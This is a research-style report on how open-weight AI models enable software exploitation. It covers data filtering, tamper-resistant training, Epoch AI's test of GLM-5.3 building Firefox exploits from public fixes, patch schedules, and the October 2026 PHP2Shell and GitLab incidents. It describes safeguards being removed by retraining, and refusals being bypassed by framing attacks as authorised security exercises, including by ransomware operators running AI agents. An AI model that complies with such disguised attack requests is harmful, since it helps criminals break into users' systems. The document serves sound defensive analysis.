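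Results from AI companies are more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data, which cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent relative to chance. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Halving the data may be too little, since the model can learn the same facts from the remaining half.

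A newer method would let a developer keep sensitive knowledge for trusted users and remove it from the public download. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate group of neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, the updates go mostly to that group, and the general weights often stay frozen. Deleting the group afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the text.

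The research tested the method on cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and specialised code. In a model of 800 million parameters, deleting the groups worked nearly as well as filtering the text out of the training data, and resisted retraining about as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the method promising for open-weight models, according to a press release from AE Studio, the company that led the research. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model.

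The cybersecurity result is encouraging but indirect, because Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the next token of security text and did not test them on attacks. They also found that larger models lost more relative to an unaltered model of the same size, yet still knew more about the removed subjects than small models did. How useful a model is to an attacker depends on the ability it still has, not on how much it lost.

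### Making safeguards expensive to remove

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that already has dangerous knowledge and tries to make that knowledge hard to recover. One technique, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity while ordinary text produces the same activity as before. Developers can also train the model to resist simulated attacks, in which a program disturbs the model's internal activity to bring back the unwanted behaviour. Ideally, undoing the safeguard would take about as many resources as training the model again.

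Existing methods fall far short of lasting protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best ones withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods. So few examples could not have taught the model the missing knowledge, which means the model must still have had it. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same weakness when harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking.

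Work on cyber safeguards has the further problem that it tests knowledge instead of skill. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to do badly on questions about offensive security while still answering general computing questions. The method worked well on multiple-choice questions, but a model that fails them may still be able to read a patch, try an input and learn from the crash.

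Making safeguards more expensive to remove also helps less than it seems to, because only one person or group has to pay for the removal. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. In a hypothetical case where the work costs $100,000 and 1,000 people download the altered model, the cost is $100 per person. A safeguard that would deter nearly every individual attacker can therefore still fail if one well-funded group removes it and shares the result.

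The UK AI Security Institute set out existing methods and open problems for downloadable models in August 2025. Some of its researchers then helped write *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. Tse and colleagues write that researchers have not established which training material produces which abilities. This gap is especially a problem for cybersecurity because a developer who wants to remove exploit-writing skill doesn't know what to leave out of the training data.

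### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

If safeguards in the weights can't be trusted to last, a developer can assume that attackers will remove them, and can test the model without them before release. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before it was published in August 2025. They considered an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, until it refused almost none, and then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

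For the hacking part, gpt-oss practised on 264 competition challenges, which involve breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. It could use a command line, standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with the solutions. After this training, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model. On five simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints.

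The researchers traced most of the failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, used its tools clumsily and abandoned good approaches too early. Removing its refusals had not helped, because the original model never refused these tasks. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts would be conspicuous on a live system, but someone turning a patch into an exploit can work unobserved on a private copy of the software.

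OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged even the modified model to fall short of "High" ability in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the unmodified model. That judgment was reasonable for the model and methods of the time. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and that more elaborate agent software might have improved the model's performance.

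A test like this can also go out of date after the weights are public, when it's too late to act on a worse result. A June test of the worst anyone could do with GLM-5.2 would have had to anticipate the exploit-building skill that Z.ai got out of the same base model by August, with GLM-5.3.

Developers usually judge the results against what people can already download. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the US company trained versions of its model Inkling to comply with harmful requests before it released the weights in 2026. These versions did no better at cyber and weapons tasks than existing open-weight models. The test was milder than OpenAI's, since the company describes training the versions to comply, not to become better hackers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison. Its model attempted 50 hacking challenges from Irregular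 and performed similarly to comparable open-weight models.

The comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally good one. It offers much less protection over many releases. If each new model may be 5 percent better than the best one already available, the tenth can be 63 percent better than the best model at the start without any release failing the test. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advised developers to also consider a model's absolute risk.

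### Why cyber is harder than biology

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and materials make a procedure work. Thinking Machines argues that models learn these findings from particular documents and cannot easily work them out by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies. In other researchers' work, for instance, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

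Exploiting software depends much more on general skill. An agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it could fail, run it and revise the guess, as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), supports this view. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," the company writes, as quoted by Claw Times. It attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one Firefox test, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while the previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

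Anthropic's statement does not rule out that the training data included security text or that some coding exercises involved fixing vulnerabilities, and outsiders cannot check it. But it fits the gpt-oss result, where extra hacking practice did little to improve a model that was still a poor agent.

N-day attacks pose a second difficulty, because the attacker can supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passages, but none of the defences held up against retraining and passages together. Someone exploiting a published vulnerability can supply the CVE entry and the patch in the same way. The 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's patch test became public after the models' training data ended, so no filter could have removed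 facts about them. Mythos Preview still exploited eight.

The comparison with the biology questions isn't exact, because the researchers wrote those questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the passage, whereas a patch does not explain how to get past a browser's defences. A model that had never read about such techniques might trigger the flaw and get no further, as most models did on *ExploitBench*. An agent with web access could look the techniques up, but reading a description once may be much less useful than having learned from thousands of examples.

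None of these studies tested that possibility directly by training a model without security text and asking it to turn a patch into an exploit. Such a model might also be worse at writing secure code, because programmers learn to avoid a flaw partly by reading how attackers exploit it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

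### How much specialised training adds

Even if a developer has to train a model to code, the developer could leave out exercises that reward the model for finding or exploiting software flaws. If much of the model's skill at exploiting flaws comes from those exercises, dropping them would make the downloaded model less useful to attackers. Thinking Machines doubts the common assumption that dangerous abilities simply appear as models become more intelligent, and complains that some researchers treat hacking scores as one more benchmark to improve.

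GLM-5.3 gives this argument some support. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, its exploitation scores more than doubled after training that included security tasks, while its score on Z.ai's own coding test rose by only 50 percent. The two scales aren't comparable, so the difference only hints that the security tasks mattered. Z.ai also changed the other practice tasks, and the model card calls the hacking skill "emergent". To separate the two causes, Z.ai would have to repeat the training without the security tasks and compare the results.

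Leaving exploit-writing exercises out of a model's training would probably slow some attackers down. But a group with enough money could add them later, much as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and stronger base models may benefit more from this practice than gpt-oss did. Leaving the exercises out therefore seems more likely to gain months than to keep exploit writing out of open-weight models permanently. It would also affect defenders, who need the same skill to confirm that a flaw is real.

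### Releasing in stages

Staged release is meant to give others time to prepare before a model's weights are published, because the safeguards may later be removed. Thinking Machines proposes to give access first to vetted defenders through its own servers, then to the public with monitoring, and to publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publication, customers could adapt the model to their needs on the company's servers. This would give them much of the benefit of an open model while letting the company watch for misuse and withdraw access.

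A framework by Tse and colleagues, developed by Z.ai and Concordia AI and published in November 2026, divides models into three zones. Developers publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones and suspend the release of red ones. A model is green only if the risk remains acceptable after someone has removed its refusals or trained it to do harm. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although Z.ai announced at the outset roughly when it would release the weights. Under Thinking Machines' proposal, the release of the weights would not automatically follow the earlier stages.

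Among the major open-weight developers, OpenAI has gone furthest in practice by filtering biology data and running a full worst-case test for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines tested Inkling without its refusals but still regards data filtering as a research question. Z.ai has staged a release, and in its framework it now recommends filtering and describes worst-case testing as necessary. Developers of biological models have adopted filtering more readily. For example, the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. None of the three language-model developers has reported filtering out exploit material or using tamper-resistant training to protect a released model against misuse for hacking.

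## Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on unreleased Firefox fixes

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether GLM-5.3 could attack current versions of Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had put in the public source code but had not yet released to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions the researchers tried (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

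This test comes closer than any earlier study to the situation that restrictions on closed models are supposed to prevent, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, the model worked from public information, and about 200 million people use Firefox.

### What the model received

The researchers set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, they gave GLM-5.3 a copy of the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version came out. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade report, they first told the model to look for fixes missing from the stable release, the version ordinary people use. The model then worked alone for up to 48 hours per attempt.

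To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker who can do this can also steal saved passwords and login cookies and use them to get into the victim's online accounts.

This task was harder than Anthropic's patch test, because GLM-5.3 had to find the security patches among ordinary changes and get past the protections of the whole browser, not just its JavaScript engine. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the fixes, because Z.ai published the weights around the end of August and the first of the six versions dates from September 17.

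### Six versions at about $1,000 each

The six versions, Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1, covered September 17 to October 26. A successful attack on each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The model saw only what was public on release day, so the test shows that each version was already open to attack when Mozilla shipped it. Some fixes were in the public code but had missed the release. Someone who installed every update on its first day could still have been attacked as soon as an attacker finished the exploit. Mozilla shipped six versions in 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would typically have had nearly five days left to use the exploit.

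The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent a total of more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six versions, that comes to about $17,000 each. A real attacker could avoid some of this expense, because attacking today's Firefox doesn't require reconstructing what was public on a date in September. Most of the rest would be a one-time cost. $1,000 is therefore a fair estimate for a group that attacks one release after another, or for someone who gets a working set-up from such a group. It is a less reliable estimate for an amateur starting from nothing, because professional AI researchers built the set-up that the imitation amateur used.

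At $1,000 per version, an attacker who made $10 from each victim (an invented figure) would break even after 100 victims. Getting people to visit the page would cost extra, but the price of the exploit itself would deter few criminals.

### The flaw that no fix revealed

Some attacks required more than a published fix. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 noticed an upcoming fix for a memory error and worked out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the target file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until loading a web page was enough to reach the file.

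On the most recent versions, every successful attack combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished one. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 independently rediscovered this second flaw in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27.

The six successes are less impressive as a set because several of them relied on the same flaw. The researchers expect its repair to make similar attacks on Firefox 159.0 at least substantially harder, but it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 could still carry one out.

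Releasing the published fixes faster would still have blocked these attacks, because the attacker first needed a flaw from the patch gap to gain limited control of the browser. The second flaw then turned that control into access to files. But a model that can find one of the two flaws unaided may eventually find both, and no release schedule prevents such a zero-day attack.

The second flaw also weakens the argument that defenders with better models will find every flaw first. Mozilla had been searching Firefox for flaws with leading Anthropic and OpenAI models since February, yet a downloadable model somewhat weaker than the best of them repeatedly found a serious flaw that Mozilla had not yet fixed.

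### No provider intervened

The researchers ran GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and encountered no refusals and triggered no safeguards. They had described the task as a security exercise, but Ament and colleagues write that their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

The researchers sent their requests through companies that could have monitored them, unlike an attacker running a private copy of the model. Z.ai had announced screening and monitoring for its own service. The attempts were long and expensive, which should have made them easier to notice than a single question in a chat. A provider may have recorded a warning without acting on it, but that would not have stopped an attacker.

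Fasano and colleagues had already shown that simple techniques usually defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards. Epoch AI only had to present the work as an exercise, a pretext much like the one that the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude. Epoch AI didn't test how Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers would have handled the same disguised work, and the *ExploitGym* test gave OpenAI's filters only undisguised requests. Blocking the work at OpenAI would not have helped Firefox users much in October, since the attacker could have switched to a provider that allowed it.

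### The failure on Chrome

Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome in a similar way, but failed. Ament and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available to download a few days after their report.

Their caution is reasonable, but an attack on Chrome was probably more expensive for GLM-5.3 at that time, since the same model with similar spending succeeded six times against Firefox and never against Chrome. This doesn't show that Chrome has fewer flaws. The recent Firefox attacks depended on one unpublished flaw that the model could find reliably, and Chrome may have lacked an equally convenient one that month. In Anthropic's September test, the lighter version of GLM-5.3 had built an attack on Chrome for about $20, so such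 models can attack Chrome under other conditions.

The test does not show that Google's faster updates caused the result. The two browsers also differ in their code and defences, and Epoch AI did not test the effect of each difference separately.

### Disguising a fix

When Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code, it describes them as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaws. GLM-5.3 still identified them as security fixes.

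In July, PentesterLab (2026), which publishes security training, had suggested taking such disguises further. It argued that padding a patch with irrelevant changes no longer works, but that maintainers might still hide a fix by presenting it as an optimisation or a routine cleanup. The Firefox result is evidence against this idea, because a model can ignore the description and work out from the code what an attacker could have done before the change.

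Two of PentesterLab's other suggestions change the code as well as the label, and they are stronger. A maintainer could remove a building block that attackers rely on, which may reveal less than fixing only the faulty line. Or the maintainer could reorganise the surrounding code some time before the security release. Both take more work than a narrow fix, and larger changes are more likely to break something.

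Mozilla also restricts access to reports of repaired security flaws until most users have received the update, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) of the Firefox security team in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. It has gone back to withholding regression tests until the patch ships, according to Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, a Russian news report on Mozilla's plans. Withholding the tests is sensible and does users no harm, but the protection is limited, since Mythos Preview built its Firefox exploits without them or the bug reports.

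### Keeping a fix private until release

Epoch AI's first recommendation is to keep fixes private until users can install them, as Microsoft already does with Windows. GLM-5.3 would then not have had the patch-gap flaws it started from.

Secrecy is hard to combine with testing. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, breaks patching into six stages:

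- triage, in which someone confirms the report and assigns it to a developer
- writing and reviewing the fix
- testing, which may include a trial release to a limited group of users
- review by outside partners, such as the mobile carriers that approve some phone updates
- delivery to users' devices
- activation, which may require a restart

A trial release gives the fix to anyone who joins the trial. Even if the source code stays private, an attacker can compare the compiled programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. A software maker that wants to keep a fix secret therefore has to skip the public trial and rely on its own testers, which makes a faulty fix more likely. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on compiled programs but expect them to improve at this too.

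Mozilla and Google can afford private code repositories and staff to test the code in them, but volunteer projects often can't. Their maintainers rely on outsiders to review changes, which outsiders can't do if the changes are private. PentesterLab doubts that open-source projects can solve the problem without giving up the transparency that defines them.

Keeping a fix private also helps only while nobody else finds the flaw. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) reports that the cohttp case led Simon Willison to call for new ways of handling open-source flaws. Maintainers would do best to keep a fix private for a few days while they prepare it for release.

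### Releasing more often

Mozilla and Google have both shortened their browser release schedules. Besides moving Firefox to weekly updates, Mozilla halved its main release cycle in 2026. In September, Google began releasing a new major version of Chrome every two weeks (Lilly, *Google Doubles Chrome Update Velocity With New 2-Week Patch Schedule*, 2026). Ament and colleagues describe Chrome's smaller updates as weekly, but Google had announced in July that it would move to two a week (Lilly, *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates*, 2026).

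Frequent releases shorten only part of the wait. Suppose a maker releases every *T* days and tests each public fix for *s* days before it can go into the next release. The average wait is then:

*T*/2 + *s*

Antipov reports that Mozilla still needs several days of testing before a browser release. If testing takes three days, an attacker can use a typical fix for this long before users can install it:

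| Release schedule | Average wait | Usable if the exploit takes 12 hours | Usable if the exploit takes 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 28 days | 17 days | 16.5 days | 15 days |
| Weekly | 6.5 days | 6 days | 4.5 days |
| Twice a week | 4.75 days | 4.25 days | 2.75 days |
| Daily | 3.5 days | 3 days | 1.5 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases shortens the wait by more than ten days, but moving from weekly to daily saves only three more, because testing then takes up most of the wait. To go further, a software maker has to test faster or keep the fix private during testing.

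Mozilla has also released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports a similar increase for Chrome, with 1,072 security flaws fixed in two June versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. If the same share of Mozilla's fixes is exploitable as before, attackers would have about two and a half times as many usable flaws at any moment, because there are seven times as many fixes and each is usable for six days instead of 16.5. Fixing the flaws still makes the browser safer, but the faster schedule has not fully offset the larger number of clues that the fixes give attackers.

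Some large vendors also have emergency systems that deliver fixes much faster than ordinary updates. Silvanovich says these suit small numbers of vulnerabilities, but Firefox 159 alone contained 167 security patches, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Mozilla could use such a system for the few fixes that would help attackers most, if it can identify those fixes in advance.

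Google is developing a way to patch Chrome while it runs without disturbing open tabs, which would remove a common reason for postponing a restart. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) also describes using Gemini models to find, sort and repair flaws.

Few other products can release fixes as quickly as browsers. Phone updates may have to wait for a carrier, and Epoch AI's researchers are especially worried about phones and the software in internet routers, where a fix can take weeks or months to arrive. If an open-weight model can use a published fix to build an exploit within two days, attackers have nearly all of that time to use it.

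### Separating fixes that attackers could combine

A full attack on Firefox normally requires at least two flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a sandbox escape is useful only to an attacker who already controls the process inside the sandbox.

Ament and colleagues therefore advise makers not to fix flaws at the same time if attackers could chain them together. Mozilla has a similar plan, which its engineer Bobby Holley described in late October. Mozilla would group fixes by layer of defence and time them so that the patch gaps for different layers do not overlap. A published fix would then give an attacker at most one part of the chain.

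The plan would have done little against the latest attacks in Epoch AI's test, in which GLM-5.3 took only one flaw from the patch gap and found the other itself. Mozilla answers that searches with the best available models will leave fewer flaws for attackers to find. They may well do so eventually, but eight months of such searches had missed the second flaw.

Separating fixes also means delaying some of them, which leaves users exposed to the original flaw in the meantime. Holley says Mozilla does not want to slow repairs for the sake of the scheme, which will require coordinating several development processes. Mozilla had not announced a start date by the end of October.

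### Changes to disclosure rules

Researchers who find a flaw have long given the software's maker up to 90 days to release a patch before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero made this period popular. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security expert Himanshu Anand's view that the assumptions behind it no longer hold, starting with the idea that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. If several people with similar models are likely to find the same flaw, a maker who takes the full 90 days leaves users exposed to the other finders. A shorter period would put pressure on slow companies, but also on volunteers who already receive more reports than they can handle.

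Software makers do not have to assign a CVE identifier to a flaw they discover themselves, and Mozilla used to group many of its internally found memory errors under one identifier. It now publishes a separate advisory for each, in anticipation of a change to the CVE numbering rules that was still only a possibility when Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote in early November. They warn that CVE counts are a poor measure of security. A maker that lists each flaw separately will seem to have more flaws than one that groups or omits them.

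Separate entries show administrators more precisely what an update fixes. They reveal little new to an attacker with a capable model, since GLM-5.3 could identify Firefox's security fixes before any advisory existed.

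## The security incidents of October 2026 and the dispute over restrictions

While Epoch AI was testing GLM-5.3 on Firefox in October 2026, the makers of several widely used programs disclosed critical flaws within days of one another, and attackers soon began exploiting some of the flaws. People online called the episode "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight cases from the worst week. The best known involved PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and GitLab, which companies use to store and manage source code. In another, someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

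Investigators confirmed much less damage than the alarm suggested, though some of it was serious. People who disagree about restricting AI models could test their claims against real attacks from that month.

### How AI turned an old suspicion about PHP into an exploit

The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. A PHP developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024, after an outside security audit. Nobody could find a way to exploit it then, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team could not reach the consensus it needed. The PHP Foundation, in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

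On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. Calif was auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. OpenAI independently reported the root cause the same day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on August 24. Silcock says that Calif and Wiz worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the August and September reports with making the full danger clear.

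Three teams found the same flaw within two weeks, so an attacker with a similar model could probably have found it too. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority and worked weekends, but the release still came 71 days after Calif's report.

### The leak

PHP planned to publish the fix on October 22. On October 20, the flaws' CVE identifiers began to circulate online, and PHP moved the release to October 21.

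| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers begin to circulate |
| October 20, 19:33 | PHP announces a release for the next day |
| October 20, 21:57 | A decoy server receives a request that resembles the exploit |
| October 21, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's release |
| October 23–24 | An attacker breaks into about two dozen firewalls |

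According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the leaked post gave the identifiers, a severity score and the planned date, but no technical details. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a study based on decoy servers, recorded the first suspicious request about seven hours later. If the sender worked from the leak alone, this would support Madhavapeddy's view that a rumour is enough. But the sender may have known more, since the PHP Foundation blames Calif for leaking a video of the exploit, and Amazon's record, mentioned in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), is older than the leak. OffSeq's decoys only log requests, so they cannot show whether the request would have worked.

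Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, published fixes six hours before the embargo was due to end. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up. The two disagree more about facts than principle, since CERT/CC's guidance also calls for silence only while nobody else is using the flaw. Amazon's record gives Lorenc some support if the attempt it describes was real.

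PHP issues fixes only for its four newest branches. The security company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing servers that reported an older version, or 59 percent of those that reported any version. Programmers have adapted the fix to three of the older branches, but a server's owner has to find and install it.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. The Wikimedia Foundation, the British government and Japanese banks were among those affected. The owners took the sites down as a precaution, and these shutdowns were probably the most widespread harm of the episode.

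### What attackers did with PHP2Shell

Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws by October 29. Dozens of experts had said that attackers would have to tailor the exploit to most targets, which helps explain the low number.

Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), a report by an Israeli security company, describes an attacker who combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. The attacker found about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were reachable from the internet, narrowed them down to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and took full control of 25 (Greig counts 24). On most of the 25, the attacker only left a way to return. At an organisation linked to the US government,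 the attacker went on to the internal directory of user accounts and extracted login details.

Most of these attacks came two or three days after PHP's release, but that release could not have protected the victims because their firewalls ran a version of PHP that no longer gets fixes. The owners had to wait for a patch from the firewall's maker, which Dream did not name. On October 28, Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on its own firewalls, and The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) suggests that the two reports may concern the same events. Palo Alto did not expect to finish the fixes for some versions until October 29 or 30. If its firewalls were the ones attacked, owners of those versions had no patch to install in time, though they could have taken the management page off the internet.

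Dream, which sells an AI security product, calls the operation AI-assisted, but its evidence is weak. The attacker's server had Claude Code installed and a hacking platform configured to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream has no direct evidence that any of these tools wrote the exploit. It infers AI help from the style and consistency of about 40 scripts. It does not think the attack was fully autonomous.

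The attribution to China is based on the attacker's use of the Chinese language and of Chinese tools and models. The models are weak evidence, since people everywhere, including Madhavapeddy, use DeepSeek. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who tracked the PHP attacks, independently thought the pattern fitted a known Chinese group.

In another prominent case, Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, withdrew its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). Unit 42 had reported that the attackers obtained password data and login secrets within two hours. It suspected an AI agent, partly because the commands carried labels that make their output easy for a program to read, but an ordinary script could print the same labels. The intrusion did happen,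 but nobody has established how the attackers got in.

The same article covers a campaign against 216 servers, which the security company CYFIRMA attributes to North Korean attackers with moderate confidence. CYFIRMA saw the attackers scanning these servers but did not report any breaches.

### GitLab

On August 17, GitLab fixed a flaw that let outsiders change or delete public projects. Attackers were exploiting it roughly two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. The security company Field Effect notes that researchers had reproduced the flaw within minutes from the public patch information. In September, one day after another GitLab flaw was disclosed, attackers began exploiting it to read files on the server (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal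 agencies three days to install the fix for this second flaw (Fadilpašić, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*, 2026).

Two GitLab flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 became public in October. The fixes that GitLab published on October 12 did not cover the second flaw, so administrators had to update again within about ten days (eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). The second flaw affected releases going back 12 years.

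An attacker tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a widely used version of Linux. The project rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was still in its copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on (The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

The GitLab attacks were fast, but speed alone does not show that the attackers used AI. The August flaw was simple to exploit once an attacker had found a vulnerable server, and a competent person could have developed an exploit from the patch in a day or two.

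### Ransomware crews and their agents

Much better evidence of AI agents exploiting published vulnerabilities comes from a server that a Russian-speaking operator left exposed. The operator worked with affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The security company SOCRadar found logs of 8,257 messages in 133 sessions and estimated that the operator had targeted 62 organisations. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that a person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion.

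The records show attacks through three published flaws in remote-access and hosting software, one of them from 2024, and work on four more. So these criminals did not need to exploit new flaws before victims patched them, because enough victims had left old ones unpatched. However, SOCRadar thinks that reused passwords helped the operator most. In one case, a single password worked for a victim's remote access, servers and backups. The operator had mixed results against security software on victims' machines.

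The agent ran on commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. When a model refused, the operator usually kept using the same model and presented the request as an authorised security test, the pretext that had worked on Claude in 2025.

A second exposed server belonged to an operator linked to China. The security firm VULONE counted 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days against governments and companies across Asia, with access to 48 systems (*China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*). If accurate, this is a much faster pace than the 2025 espionage campaign's roughly 30 targets suggest, though the two investigations may have counted differently.

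### How fast, and how many

In the GitLab and firewall cases, attacks came one to three days after a public fix. These cases are a poor guide to the typical flaw, because a flaw that attackers ignore for a year makes no headlines. The average of minus seven days that Madhavapeddy cites for 2026 has a related weakness. Such averages can include only exploited flaws, so they measure how soon attacks come but not how often flaws are attacked. For the owner of a GitLab server, the short times are still the ones to plan for.

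The number of published vulnerabilities is also rising, and Lambert describes the growth as exponential. CVE identifiers can't be used to count them, because the CVE Program hands out numbers in blocks and some go unused. For example, one of the October flaws is CVE-2026-111943, while the GitLab flaw fixed on August 17 is number 19478 and the cohttp flaw, catalogued twelve days later, is number 82481.

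Most of the growth in entries probably comes from defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it, so an entry usually means that the software's maker found the flaw or was told about it. Mozilla's sevenfold increase in security fixes came after it began searching Firefox with AI models. PHP's security team has published 15 CVEs since July 1, and has worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The rise in entries is therefore a poor measure of the danger from attackers' models.

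The share of new entries that came from AI is harder to establish. CVE records do not have to include how a vulnerability was found, and human and AI contributions can be hard to separate. In the case of PHP2Shell, a person noticed the weakness in 2024, and teams using models showed in 2026 what an attacker could do with it.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

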